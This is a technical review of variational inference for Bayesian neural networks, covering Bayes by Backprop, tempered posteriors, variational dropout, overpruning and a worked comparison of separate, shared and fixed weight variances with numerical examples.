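# Learned per-weight variances in variational Bayesian deep networks

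## Neural networks with a probability distribution over their weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The weights are the adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a list of class probabilities. Ordinary training looks for a single good setting of the weights, while Bayesian training looks for the range of settings that fit the data and averages their predictions, in the hope that the average will be less confident where the data are consistent with several answers.

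The distribution over a large network's weights has to be simple. Commonly, each weight has its own Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance. The means play much the same role as ordinary weights, and there is little disagreement about how to find them. There is less agreement about the variances. A training procedure can learn one for every weight by gradient descent, compute them from the curvature of the loss, make many weights share one, or set a single noise level for the whole network. These choices produce different networks, and it is not obvious how much is lost by using one variance in place of millions.

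### From prior to prediction

Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w chosen before any data arrive. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the standard choice as an isotropic Gaussian, which means that every weight has the same independent bell curve, normally centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product:

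p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The result is the posterior, which is high for weights that explain the data well and that the prior does not rule out. Ordinary training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) is meant to find the highest point of the posterior under a Gaussian prior.

To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the network's output over the posterior. No one can compute this average exactly for a deep network, so in practice one draws S settings of the weights and averages the S predictions (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*). If three sampled networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that a picture shows a cat, the prediction is 0.6.

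The obstacle to computing the posterior is its denominator p(D), the evidence, which is the integral of p(D | w) p(w) over every possible setting of the weights. The integral has no closed form, and approximating it on a grid with only ten values per weight would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations for a network of a hundred weights. Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, notes that the integral is intractable even for the simplest networks.

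The posterior also has many equivalent peaks, which makes the problem harder. Two hidden units in the same layer can swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the function the network computes. A layer of ν units therefore contributes ν! equivalent peaks, which is 3,628,800 for a layer of ten. Sampling methods can explore the posterior, but the most trusted of them, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, has to run the network over the entire dataset several times to produce one sample, and Ober points out that it is very hard to tell whether the sampler has converged.

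### The variational objective

Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. One picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. That member is the variational posterior, q. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they part. The search looks circular, since the posterior is the unknown, but the identity below, which Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) derive in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, gets around the problem:

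log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

The log marginal likelihood of the data does not depend on q, and it equals the evidence lower bound (ELBO) plus the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Raising the ELBO therefore lowers that divergence by the same amount. The ELBO is the expected log-likelihood under q minus the KL divergence from q to the prior, and both terms can be estimated.

It is convenient to flip the sign and to put an adjustable number in front of the data term. Write ℓ(w) for the average loss over the N training examples, meaning the average of −log p(y | x, w). The objective to minimise is then

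L(q) = λ × E_q[ℓ(w)] + KL(q ‖ p)

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The number λ is the data weight. With λ = N the first term is the total loss over the dataset, L(q) is exactly the negative ELBO, and the procedure is standard Bayesian inference. With λ = 2N it is as if every example appeared twice, which is why another name for λ is the effective sample size.

Papers define λ differently. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, also write λ, but their data weight is λ times the number of examples. Wenzel et al. and Ober instead multiply the KL term by λ, so a smaller λ means a larger data weight. For example, a KL multiplier of 1/10 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, gives a data weight of 500,000. Ober warns that an ELBO with a KL multiplier below one is no longer a valid lower bound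 on log p(D), so it is no longer useful for comparing models.

### The mean-field Gaussian

The usual family for q is the mean-field Gaussian, in which each weight w_j is an independent Gaussian with its own mean μ_j and its own variance σ_j². A network with d weights then has 2d numbers to train. To sample a network from q, one draws a standard normal number ε for each weight and computes

w = μ + σε

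This form also helps with training. The randomness comes from ε, which has no trainable parameters, so gradients of the loss pass through the sampled weight to both μ and σ.

With a zero-mean Gaussian prior of variance s², each weight adds the following amount to the KL term:

½ [ σ²/s² + μ²/s² − 1 − log(σ²/s²) ]

The logarithm grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so near-certainty about a weight incurs a large penalty. A weight with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the prior's adds nothing to the penalty, while the same weight with a tenth of that standard deviation adds about 1.8. The expected loss favors a smaller variance wherever noise in a weight would make the predictions worse, and each variance settles where the two effects balance.

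A mean-field q makes the strong assumption that the weights are independent, so it cannot represent two weights that may vary freely as long as their sum stays constant. But it needs only twice the memory of the weights, whereas a full covariance matrix has on the order of d² entries. A shared-variance, or isotropic, q keeps a separate mean for each weight but uses one variance for all of them, so it needs only d + 1 numbers.

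Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, already learns a separate variance for each weight by gradient descent, so separate variances are not a recent addition. In the paper's words, each weight has "its own quantity of uncertainty". Other methods differ from it in how they obtain the variances, whether weights share them, and whether a global number rescales them. IVON, an optimiser that computes variances from curvature, fits the same kind of distribution q over the weights, and Cheng and colleagues describe it as differing only slightly from Bayes by Backprop in how it fits q.

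### Tempered, cold and annealed

Researchers often move away from λ = N because deep networks frequently predict better when the distribution over weights is narrower than standard inference would make it. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) distinguishes two permanent ways to narrow it. A tempered posterior raises only the likelihood to a power, while a cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. Arbel and colleagues, however, use "tempered" for the version that scales both.

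Changing λ in L(q) gives a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to the power 1/T. Wenzel and colleagues prove this in an appendix. The KL divergence from q to this posterior equals the KL divergence from q to the prior, plus N/T times the expected average loss, plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is L(q) with λ = N/T. A cold posterior also requires changing the prior, which for a Gaussian prior means multiplying its variance by T.

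Suppose the data alone favour a value of 2 for a single weight w, with a precision (one over the variance) of 3, and the prior is centred on 0 with a precision of 1. The precisions add, so the posterior precision is 4. The posterior mean is the average of the two centres weighted by their precisions, (3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/4 = 1.5.

| Posterior | Precision from data | Precision from prior | Mean | Variance |
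|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (λ = N) | 3 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.250 |
| Tempered (λ = 4N) | 12 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.077 |
| Cold (T = 1/4) | 12 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.063 |

Tempering narrows the curve and moves its mean towards the data, whereas cooling multiplies the variance by T without changing the mean. The same holds for linear regression with any number of weights, as *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) shows for the exact posterior and *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows for its mean-field approximation. In deep networks, which are not linear, both tempering and cooling can shift the mean of a fitted q.

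Aitchison observes, however, that with Gaussian priors a cold posterior is the same as a tempered posterior with a different prior variance. In the example, tempering with λ = 4N and a prior precision of 4 reproduces the last row exactly. An experimenter who tunes the prior variance can therefore reach either posterior from the other. If the prior is held fixed, the two posteriors differ, and results for one do not automatically apply to the other.

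Annealing changes the objective temporarily. A typical schedule multiplies the KL term by a factor that rises from near zero to one early in training, so the data weight starts far above N and falls to N. Once the factor reaches one, the objective is the standard one, with the same minima as without annealing. The schedule can still affect the result, because the objective for a deep network has many minima and the early phase influences which one gradient descent settles into. If the factor stops short of one, training ends at a tempered posterior, even if the schedule is called annealing.

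Blundell and colleagues use a method related to annealing that repeats in every pass through the data. They split the KL term unevenly over the M minibatches, the small portions of data used to compute each gradient, and give minibatch i the share 2^(M−i)/(2^M − 1). With ten minibatches, the first carries about half of the KL term and the last about a thousandth. The shares add up to one, so the expected total over a pass is still the standard objective. Blundell and colleagues reason that the prior should matter most before the network has been trained on much data, and they report that the method worked well.

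### Two kinds of uncertainty

The variances in q describe uncertainty about the weights, which the literature calls model or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, such as blurred photographs, imprecise sensors and labels on which people disagree, and it enters the model through the likelihood. Arbel and colleagues distinguish the two by the effect of collecting more data, since enough data removes epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

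The averaged prediction mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Two pictures can both get an average probability of 0.5 of showing a cat for different reasons. For the first, every sampled network gives 0.5, which indicates that the picture is ambiguous. For the second, half of the sampled networks give nearly 1 and the other half nearly 0, so the uncertainty is about which network is right. A single trained network could express the first kind of uncertainty but not the second.

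Uncertainty about weights should matter most for out-of-distribution data, meaning test inputs that do not resemble the training inputs. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the desired behaviour with a model trained on a sine wave between −π and π. Outside that interval its predictions are wrong, but its predicted standard deviation also increases, so a user can see that the predictions are unreliable. Whether a given q produces this increase in a deep network has to be tested experimentally. On in-distribution data, which resemble the training inputs, a more modest benefit to look for is that the predicted probabilities match how often the network is right.

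### Measuring calibration

Two metrics recur in the experiments, and lower is better for both. For expected calibration error (ECE), test predictions are grouped into bins by confidence. ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct label.

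Suppose a model labels ten pictures, five of cats and five of dogs. It gets four right out of the five it labels with confidence 0.9, and three right out of the five it labels with confidence 0.6. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in the first bin and match in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. A second model assigns the same labels but has confidence 0.99 on the first five pictures. A third gives every picture a 0.5 chance of being a cat.

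| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 and 0.6 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Confidence 0.99 and 0.6 | 70% | 0.095 | 0.80 |
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

Overconfidence worsens both the ECE and the NLL of the second model. Its NLL is high mostly because of a single mistake, which adds 4.6 to the sum at confidence 0.99 and would have added 2.3 at 0.9. The third model has a perfect ECE even though it has learned nothing about the pictures. Arbel and colleagues also note this weakness of ECE for any classifier that just repeats the class frequencies. NLL correctly ranks the third model below the first. ECE also depends on the number of bins, which somebody has to choose by hand. A low ECE is therefore not very informative unless the accuracy or the NLL is reported with it.

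Temperature scaling can also improve poor calibration, with little compute and no distribution over weights. It divides a trained network's output scores by one fitted number before they become probabilities. This is unrelated to the T of a cold posterior because it doesn't change the weights. Temperature scaling also affects what counts as a fair comparison between methods. For example, Arbel and colleagues discuss the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a trained network using the curvature of the loss. This approximation is significantly better calibrated than the plain network when neither is rescaled, but only marginally better when the evaluation includes rescaling.

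## Bayes by Backprop: each variance learned by gradient descent

Learning a variance for every weight began as a way to compress networks. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender who has the training inputs and labels, and a receiver who has only the inputs. To communicate the labels, the sender transmits a neural network and then a correction for each of its errors. The best network makes the whole message shortest. Sending a weight less precisely takes fewer bits, but it causes larger errors, which need longer corrections. Hinton and van Camp gave each weight a Gaussian with its own mean and variance, and showed that the number of bits needed to send the weight equals the KL divergence from that Gaussian to the prior. The expected length of the message is therefore the negative ELBO, up to a constant.

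Hinton and van Camp could compute the derivatives exactly, but only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Their test task was to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements each, with 105 training molecules and a network of 521 weights. The network's squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. The best ordinary weight decay gave 0.317, and training with no penalty gave 0.967. However, the shortest message came from a network that predicted the average for every molecule, a result they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing weights. They avoided this solution by annealing: they multiplied the weights' part of the message length by 0.05 at first and raised the factor gradually to 1.

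*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) extended the method to almost any differentiable network by sampling the weights instead of integrating over them. The gradient for a variance is half the average second derivative of the loss, a link between variance and curvature that IVON also relies on. Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so Graves used squared first derivatives instead. The two agree only if the network models the data perfectly, so the gradient is biased. On 192 test sentences from TIMIT, a dataset of recorded speech, learned variances gave an error of 23.8% in recognising speech sounds, a modest improvement over the 24.7% from a single fixed noise level with the same kind of prior. Training without noise or a penalty gave 27.1%.

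Blundell and colleagues removed the bias. They also estimated the KL term from the sampled weights, so the method works with priors for which the KL divergence has no closed form.

### One training step

A standard deviation has to stay positive, but gradient descent can push a parameter to any value. Blundell and colleagues therefore train a parameter ρ for each weight and set σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), which is positive for every ρ. For one draw of the weights, the cost is

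f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w)

and the average of f over q is the negative ELBO. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a standard normal number ε for each weight.
2. Compute the weights w = μ + log(1 + exp(ρ)) × ε.
3. Run the network with these weights and find ∂f/∂w by backpropagation.
4. Compute the gradient for μ, which is ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ, and the gradient for ρ, which is ∂f/∂w × ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.
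5. Subtract the learning rate times these gradients from μ and ρ.

Each gradient has two terms because μ and ρ affect f in two ways, through the sampled weight and directly through log q. Backpropagation takes most of the computation, and both gradients use the same result from it.

Suppose a single weight has μ = 0.5 and ρ = −2.252, so that σ = 0.1. The prior is a standard normal, and the likelihood peaks at w = 0.4 with a precision of 20. If the draw is ε = 1, then w = 0.6. The data then contribute 20 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 4 to ∂f/∂w, the prior contributes 0.6, and log q contributes −ε/σ = −10, for a total of −5.4. The direct term for μ is +10, so the gradient for μ is 4.6. For ρ, the factor 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)) is 0.095 and the direct term is zero at ε = 1, so the gradient is −5.4 × 0.095 = −0.51. With a learning rate of 0.01, μ falls from 0.5 to 0.454 and σ rises from 0.1000 to 0.1005.

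Both moves are in the right direction. The best mean is 0.38, and since the precisions of data and prior add up to 21, the best σ is 1/√21, or about 0.22. But the step depends on the draw:

| ε | Sampled w | Gradient for μ | Gradient for ρ | Effect on σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.99 | rises |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4.6 | −0.51 | rises |
| 2 | 0.7 | 6.7 | +0.32 | falls |

About one draw in twenty makes σ smaller, even though σ is already less than half its best value. In a real network, the noise in the other weights also changes this weight's gradient, so individual steps are much less reliable than in the example.

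### A prior with two widths

Blundell and colleagues got their best results with a prior that is a mixture of two Gaussians, both centred on zero:

p(w) = π N(w; 0, σ₁²) + (1 − π) N(w; 0, σ₂²)

The first Gaussian in the prior is wide and the second is very narrow. The experiments used values of σ₁ between 0.14 and 1 and of σ₂ between 0.0003 and 0.0025. The same π, σ₁ and σ₂ apply to every weight.

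This prior pulls small weights strongly towards zero but has much less effect on large ones. With equal mixing proportions, σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.0025, the derivative of −log p(w) at w = 0.6 is 0.6, the same as for a standard normal prior. At w = 0.002 it is about 320, compared with 0.002 for the standard normal. The narrow Gaussian has the higher density only within about 0.009 of zero. Hinton and van Camp also used a mixture, but had to replace its KL divergence with an upper bound, which sampling makes unnecessary. Blundell and colleagues kept the prior fixed during training because learning its parameters along with q gave worse results.

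The paper's uneven split of the KL term gives each minibatch half the share of the one before it and leaves the data weight λ at N. The digit experiments below used 50,000 training images in minibatches of 128, which makes about 391 minibatches per pass. Under this scheme, the first ten carry 99.9% of the KL term, and the network trains almost entirely on the likelihood for the rest of the pass.

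### Digits, curves and mushrooms

In their main experiment, Blundell and colleagues trained networks of different widths, each with two hidden layers, on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They measured the percentage of 10,000 test digits that each network misclassified. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, here with no regularisation, and dropout randomly switches off units during training.

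| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| SGD with dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

At 1,200 units, the mixture prior and dropout differ by four digits out of 10,000, which is well within chance. The two priors differ by 72 digits, and with the Gaussian prior the method did worse than plain SGD at the two larger widths. Both versions learn a separate variance for every weight, so separate variances alone do not explain the good result. The table also has no network with a single fixed or shared variance, so the contribution of separate variances cannot be measured from it. Each iteration took about twice as long as with dropout.

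The learned variances also indicate which weights can be removed. Blundell and colleagues ranked the weights of a 1,200-unit network by their signal-to-noise ratio, |μ|/σ, and set the lowest to zero. They used the network from the end of training, so its error before any weights were removed differs from the one in the table above.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 million | 1.24% |
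| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24% |
| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29% |
| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39% |

The ratios formed two separate peaks, and the 75% cut fell between them. Graves had used the same ratio in 2011 on a network of about 140,000 weights. After he removed 78% of the weights and retrained the rest, the error on TIMIT fell from 23.8% to 23.3%.

In the first of two smaller experiments on uncertainty, Blundell and colleagues fitted networks to noisy points on a wavy curve. Outside the range of the training points, the predictions of networks sampled from q spread apart, while an ordinary network settled on one curve with almost no variance. The spread is the desired behaviour on out-of-distribution data, but the evidence is a plot of one-dimensional data.

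The second was a game of deciding which mushrooms to eat. Eating an edible mushroom gains 5 points. Eating a poisonous one loses 35 points half of the time and gains 5 otherwise, for an average of −15. Leaving a mushroom alone gains nothing. The player learns whether a mushroom was a good choice only by eating it. With Bayes by Backprop, the player draws one or more networks from q for each decision and takes the action that they rate highest, a strategy known as Thompson sampling. Its decisions vary while the weights are uncertain and become more consistent as data accumulate. The other players used an ordinary network and acted at random 0%, 1% or 5% of the time. The one that never acted at random ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps. The Bayes by Backprop player tried both actions from the start and soon made almost no mistakes. The variances evidently helped exploration, although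 nobody tested whether a fixed amount of weight noise would have worked as well.

Blundell and colleagues report no calibration score, such as ECE or test NLL, for the digit networks, so the experiments do not show whether learned variances make a classifier's probabilities more accurate.

### Noise in the gradients

The networks in these experiments were small, and noisy gradients are one reason why the method was hard to scale up. Blundell and colleagues averaged up to ten draws of the weights per step, but each draw requires another pass through the network. Larger minibatches help less than one would expect. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, explain why. If all M examples in a minibatch share one draw of the weights, an unlucky draw affects all of them together. The variance of the estimated average loss is

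Var/M + Cov × (M − 1)/M

where Var is the variance of one example's loss and Cov is the covariance between the losses of two examples. Only the first term shrinks as M grows. If Var is 1 and Cov is 0.1, a minibatch of 1,000 has a variance of 0.101, about a hundred times the 0.001 that independent draws would give.

Drawing separate weights for every example would remove the covariance, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would need a million random numbers per example. Kingma and colleagues' local reparameterization trick samples the layer's outputs instead of its weights, so the layer needs only 1,000 random numbers per example. Each output, before the activation function, is a sum of inputs a_j times weights. If the weights are independent Gaussians, the sum is also Gaussian, with mean Σ a_j μ_j and variance Σ a_j² σ_j². For inputs of 1 and 2, weight means of 0.5 and −0.1, and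 standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the output has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The trick leaves q and the objective unchanged.

Kingma and colleagues measured the gradient variance in the top layer of an MNIST network, with minibatches of 1,000:

| How the noise enters | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One draw of the weights per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 |
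| One draw of the weights per example | 14,000 | 2,600 |
| Local reparameterization | 7,800 | 1,200 |
| No weight noise | 2,800 | 59 |

The local reparameterization trick reduced gradient variance by a factor of about six early in training and less than four later. Late in training, the variance was still about twenty times as high as without weight noise. An epoch took 7.4 seconds with the trick, compared with 1,635 seconds when drawing separate weights for each example. This 200-fold speed-up does not apply to Bayes by Backprop, because it draws its weights only once per minibatch.

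The reduction in variance extends beyond this experiment. In *Rao-Blackwellised Reparameterisation Gradients*, Lam, Bui and colleagues (2025) proved that the local trick is equivalent to averaging the ordinary gradient over all the weight draws that would have produced the same layer output. This averaging, called Rao-Blackwellisation, keeps the gradient unbiased and never increases its variance. But the trick requires the layer's outputs to be independent of each other given the input, and those of a convolutional layer are not, because it applies the same weights at every position of an image. Lam and colleagues derived a more general estimator that covers this case by solving a least-squares problem at each step. Bayesian networks that used it early in training reached higher likelihoods than those that used ordinary sampling.

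### Learned dropout rates

In the same paper, Kingma and colleagues connect weight noise with dropout. Standard dropout sets each input of a layer to zero with probability p. A Gaussian version multiplies each input by a random number with mean 1 and variance α = p/(1 − p). When the noise is independent for each weight, a weight θ becomes a Gaussian with mean θ and variance αθ². Gaussian dropout therefore already has a mean-field q, in which all weights share one α.

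To make this a variational method, Kingma and colleagues needed a prior for which the KL term does not depend on θ. Only the log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to every order of magnitude, meets this condition. With it, ordinary Gaussian dropout maximises the ELBO for a fixed α, and gradient ascent can learn α as well. They capped α at 1, a dropout rate of 50%, because training tended to get stuck at larger values. On MNIST and the CIFAR-10 photographs, learned rates matched or beat fixed ones, with the largest gains in small networks. The best results came from dividing the KL term by 3, which is equivalent to a data weight of 3N and seemed to prevent underfitting.

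Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the cap on α and learned a separate α for each weight. Large values of α had made the gradient noisy. If w = θ(1 + √α ε), the derivative of w with respect to θ is 1 + √α ε, which fluctuates widely when α is large. They instead wrote the same weight as w = θ + σε and trained σ directly, so the derivative is 1. Their q is then the same mean-field Gaussian as in Bayes by Backprop, and the main difference is the prior.

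The log-uniform prior favours large α, so the KL term pushes each weight towards pure noise unless that would worsen the fit to the data. After training, Molchanov and colleagues set every weight with log α above 3 to zero, which corresponds to a dropout rate above 95%. Since α is σ²/μ², this is the signal-to-noise test again, with a threshold of |μ|/σ = 0.22. A small convolutional network for MNIST kept one weight in 280 and had an error of 0.75%, against 0.80% for the original network. On CIFAR-10, a larger network with 15 layers kept one weight in 48, and its error stayed at 7.3%. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the standard form of the method as both noise-reduction tricks followed by removal of the noisiest weights.

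When Molchanov and colleagues started from random weights, many of the weights turned to noise before they learned anything useful. The resulting networks were sparser but much less accurate. Starting from a network already trained without weight noise solved the problem. Another remedy was to raise the KL term gradually from zero, much as Hinton and van Camp had done.

### Units that revert to the prior

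The sparsity looks less attractive in the experiments of Trippe and Turner (2018), *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. They fitted a mean-field Gaussian to a network with 50 hidden units on the small Boston housing regression dataset. In 39 of the units, the outgoing weight had settled close to zero with a small variance, and the distributions of all the incoming weights had returned to the prior. These units contributed almost nothing to the predictions. As training continued, the ELBO improved, but the likelihood of the data under the averaged predictions rose at first and then fell. It fell on the training set too, which is a sign of underfitting.

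To check whether poor optimisation was the cause, Trippe and Turner generated data from a network of the same size and started q at the true weights, with small variances. Units still dropped out, and more did so with fewer data points. With few data, an exact posterior would be broad over most outgoing weights, whereas q was concentrated around zero.

The KL term explains this. Once a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights no longer affect the network's output, so they can return to the prior without reducing the expected log-likelihood. Suppose a unit has 13 incoming weights and a standard normal prior on every weight. If each incoming weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, it adds 0.87 to the KL term. An outgoing weight with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 1.9, which brings the total for all 14 weights to 13.3. If the outgoing weight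 instead has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, it adds 4.1, and the incoming weights add nothing. The unit therefore stays active only if it improves the expected log-likelihood by more than the difference, 9.2. More data make that easier, which fits the simulations.

A fixed variance blocks this route because the outgoing weight can never become certain. Trippe and Turner compared the two approaches on six small regression datasets. They used one noise level for all the weights and another for the biases, and tuned both on held-out data. The table shows test NLL, and the last column is for a richer q with a full covariance matrix within each layer.

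| Dataset | Learned variances | Fixed variance | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.62 | 2.54 | 2.89 |
| Concrete | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.24 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| Power | 2.79 | 2.78 | 2.83 |
| Wine | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Yacht | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.26 |

The fixed variance did better on four of the six datasets, but the difference is more than twice its standard error only on the yacht data. This is weak evidence that fixed noise is better, and Graves's speech results support the opposite conclusion. The comparison is stronger evidence that a more flexible q need not predict better, even though it can always reach an ELBO at least as high. The full covariance did worst on every dataset, although Trippe and Turner note that it could not use the local reparameterization trick and may have had noisier gradients.

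Wider networks make the problem worse, at least in theory. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, for a fixed dataset, the predictions of the best mean-field q converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The result holds for any depth with a Gaussian likelihood and an odd activation function, such as tanh. Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021) had sketched the argument for one hidden layer in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*. The prior is a possible choice of q, with a KL of zero and an expected loss that does not depend on the width. The best q must do at least as well, so its KL term has an upper bound that is the same at every width. This bound limits how far the means can move from zero in total, and that movement affects the output less as the network gets wider.

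The 2022 proof does not extend to networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, and Coker and colleagues give a counterexample for them. Their bounds are also too loose to be informative for networks of ordinary width. But in their experiments with two data points at −1 and +1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the width passed 1,000. In Blundell and colleagues' ReLU networks with a Gaussian prior, error also rose slightly with width.

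Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, obtained an exact version for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal scale. In every optimal mean-field solution, at most one hidden unit has means that differ from zero. Even that unit drops out once the width exceeds

(n/σ_y²)² × ‖R‖² / d

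where n is the number of examples, σ_y² the noise variance of the labels, d the number of inputs and R the vector of least-squares coefficients. With 100 examples, a noise variance of 1, ten inputs and ‖R‖² = 0.5, the limit is 500 units.

A larger data weight λ counteracts the collapse, but in these linear networks no rate of growth with the width M recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior in the wide limit. Zhang and Randrianarisoa show that the average prediction can begin to respond to the data when λ grows like √M, and that it becomes the plain least-squares fit when λ grows faster. The predictive variance stays at its prior value until λ grows as fast as M. With suitable constants, growth like √M recovers the posterior mean and growth like M recovers the posterior variance.

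### Useful sparsity and underfitting

A weight can have a low |μ|/σ because it is not needed to fit the data, or because the KL term suppressed it even though it would have improved the fit. Pruning the trained network does not distinguish these explanations, since removing the weight does no further harm in either case. A more informative test is to compare the network's fit, on both training and test data, with that of a similar network trained without learned variances.

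By this standard, much of the sparsity in the classification experiments is useful. Molchanov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost no test accuracy compared with the dense original, and Blundell and colleagues' network with 95% of its weights removed had a slightly lower error than the dropout network of the same size. Trippe and Turner suspect that overpruning contributed to both results. If so, it did little damage to accuracy but could still have damaged the uncertainty estimates, which neither experiment measured. The variances of a pruned unit are misleading in any case, because its incoming weights have wide distributions that add almost no spread to the predictions, and its outgoing weight has a narrow distribution that the data may not justify.

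The Boston housing network clearly underfit, since its training fit got worse as its units dropped out. The networks that Molchanov and colleagues trained from random weights also clearly underfit, becoming sparser but much less accurate.

Molchanov and colleagues also trained on images with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Their method removed every weight, leaving a network that made the same prediction for every image. This network had a higher ELBO than one that had memorised the labels, so the objective correctly favoured learning nothing. On Hinton and van Camp's peptide data, the objective also favoured a constant prediction, although another network had less than a third of its error.

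## What separate, shared and fixed variances each favour: a worked calculation

Bayes by Backprop learns its variances through many noisy gradient steps. If the loss is roughly quadratic near a minimum, a short calculation gives the values at which the variances should settle. It also gives the penalty that the variational objective adds at each minimum, which depends on whether the weights learn separate variances, share one learned variance, or share one fixed in advance.

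### The best variance for each weight

Let H_i be the curvature of weight i, which is the second derivative of the average loss ℓ with respect to that weight. Let s be the precision of a zero-mean Gaussian prior. Under a mean-field Gaussian, the average loss is then

E_q[ℓ(w)] ≈ ℓ(μ) + ½ Σ H_i σ_i²

The slope of the loss drops out because deviations on either side of the mean cancel. The cross terms between weights drop out because the weights are independent under q. After adding the KL term, the part of the objective that involves σ_i² is

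½ [ (λH_i + s) σ_i² − 1 − log(s σ_i²) ]

and its minimum is at

σ_i² = 1/(λH_i + s)

The data contribute a precision of λH_i and the prior contributes s. A weight that does not affect the loss has zero curvature and keeps the prior variance, 1/s.

*Variational Laplace for Bayesian neural networks* (Unlu and Aitchison, 2021) derives the formula this way. *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation* (Pitas, 2019) proves the counterpart for a full covariance matrix, with the whole Hessian in place of H_i. IVON, introduced in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024), applies the same formula with a running estimate of the curvature. For losses that are not quadratic, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) proves that the best Gaussian q matches the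 log-posterior in its first and second derivatives, averaged over q. The simple formula is therefore accurate where the curvature hardly changes within the region that q covers.

### Three penalties

Substituting the best variance into the objective gives the ordinary loss with weight decay, plus a penalty that depends on the curvatures. The closest published expression to this penalty is half the log-determinant of the Hessian, which Unlu and Aitchison quote from earlier work on full covariance matrices. The comparison below, for P weights, and the numerical examples after it are original calculations.

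| Variance | Value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1/(λH_i + s) | ½ Σ log(1 + λH_i/s) |
| Shared and learned | 1/(λ·mean(H) + s) | ½ P log(1 + λ·mean(H)/s) |
| Shared and fixed | σ² | ½ λσ² ΣH_i + constant |

The constant in the last row is ½ P (sσ² − 1 − log(sσ²)), which is the same at every minimum.

Suppose a network has two weights and λ = s = 1. Three minima fit the data equally well, have weights of the same size, and differ only in their curvatures.

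| Curvatures | Total | Separate | Shared and learned | Fixed at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 101 | 2.65 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 50.5 and 50.5 | 101 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 30 and 30 | 60 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.53 |

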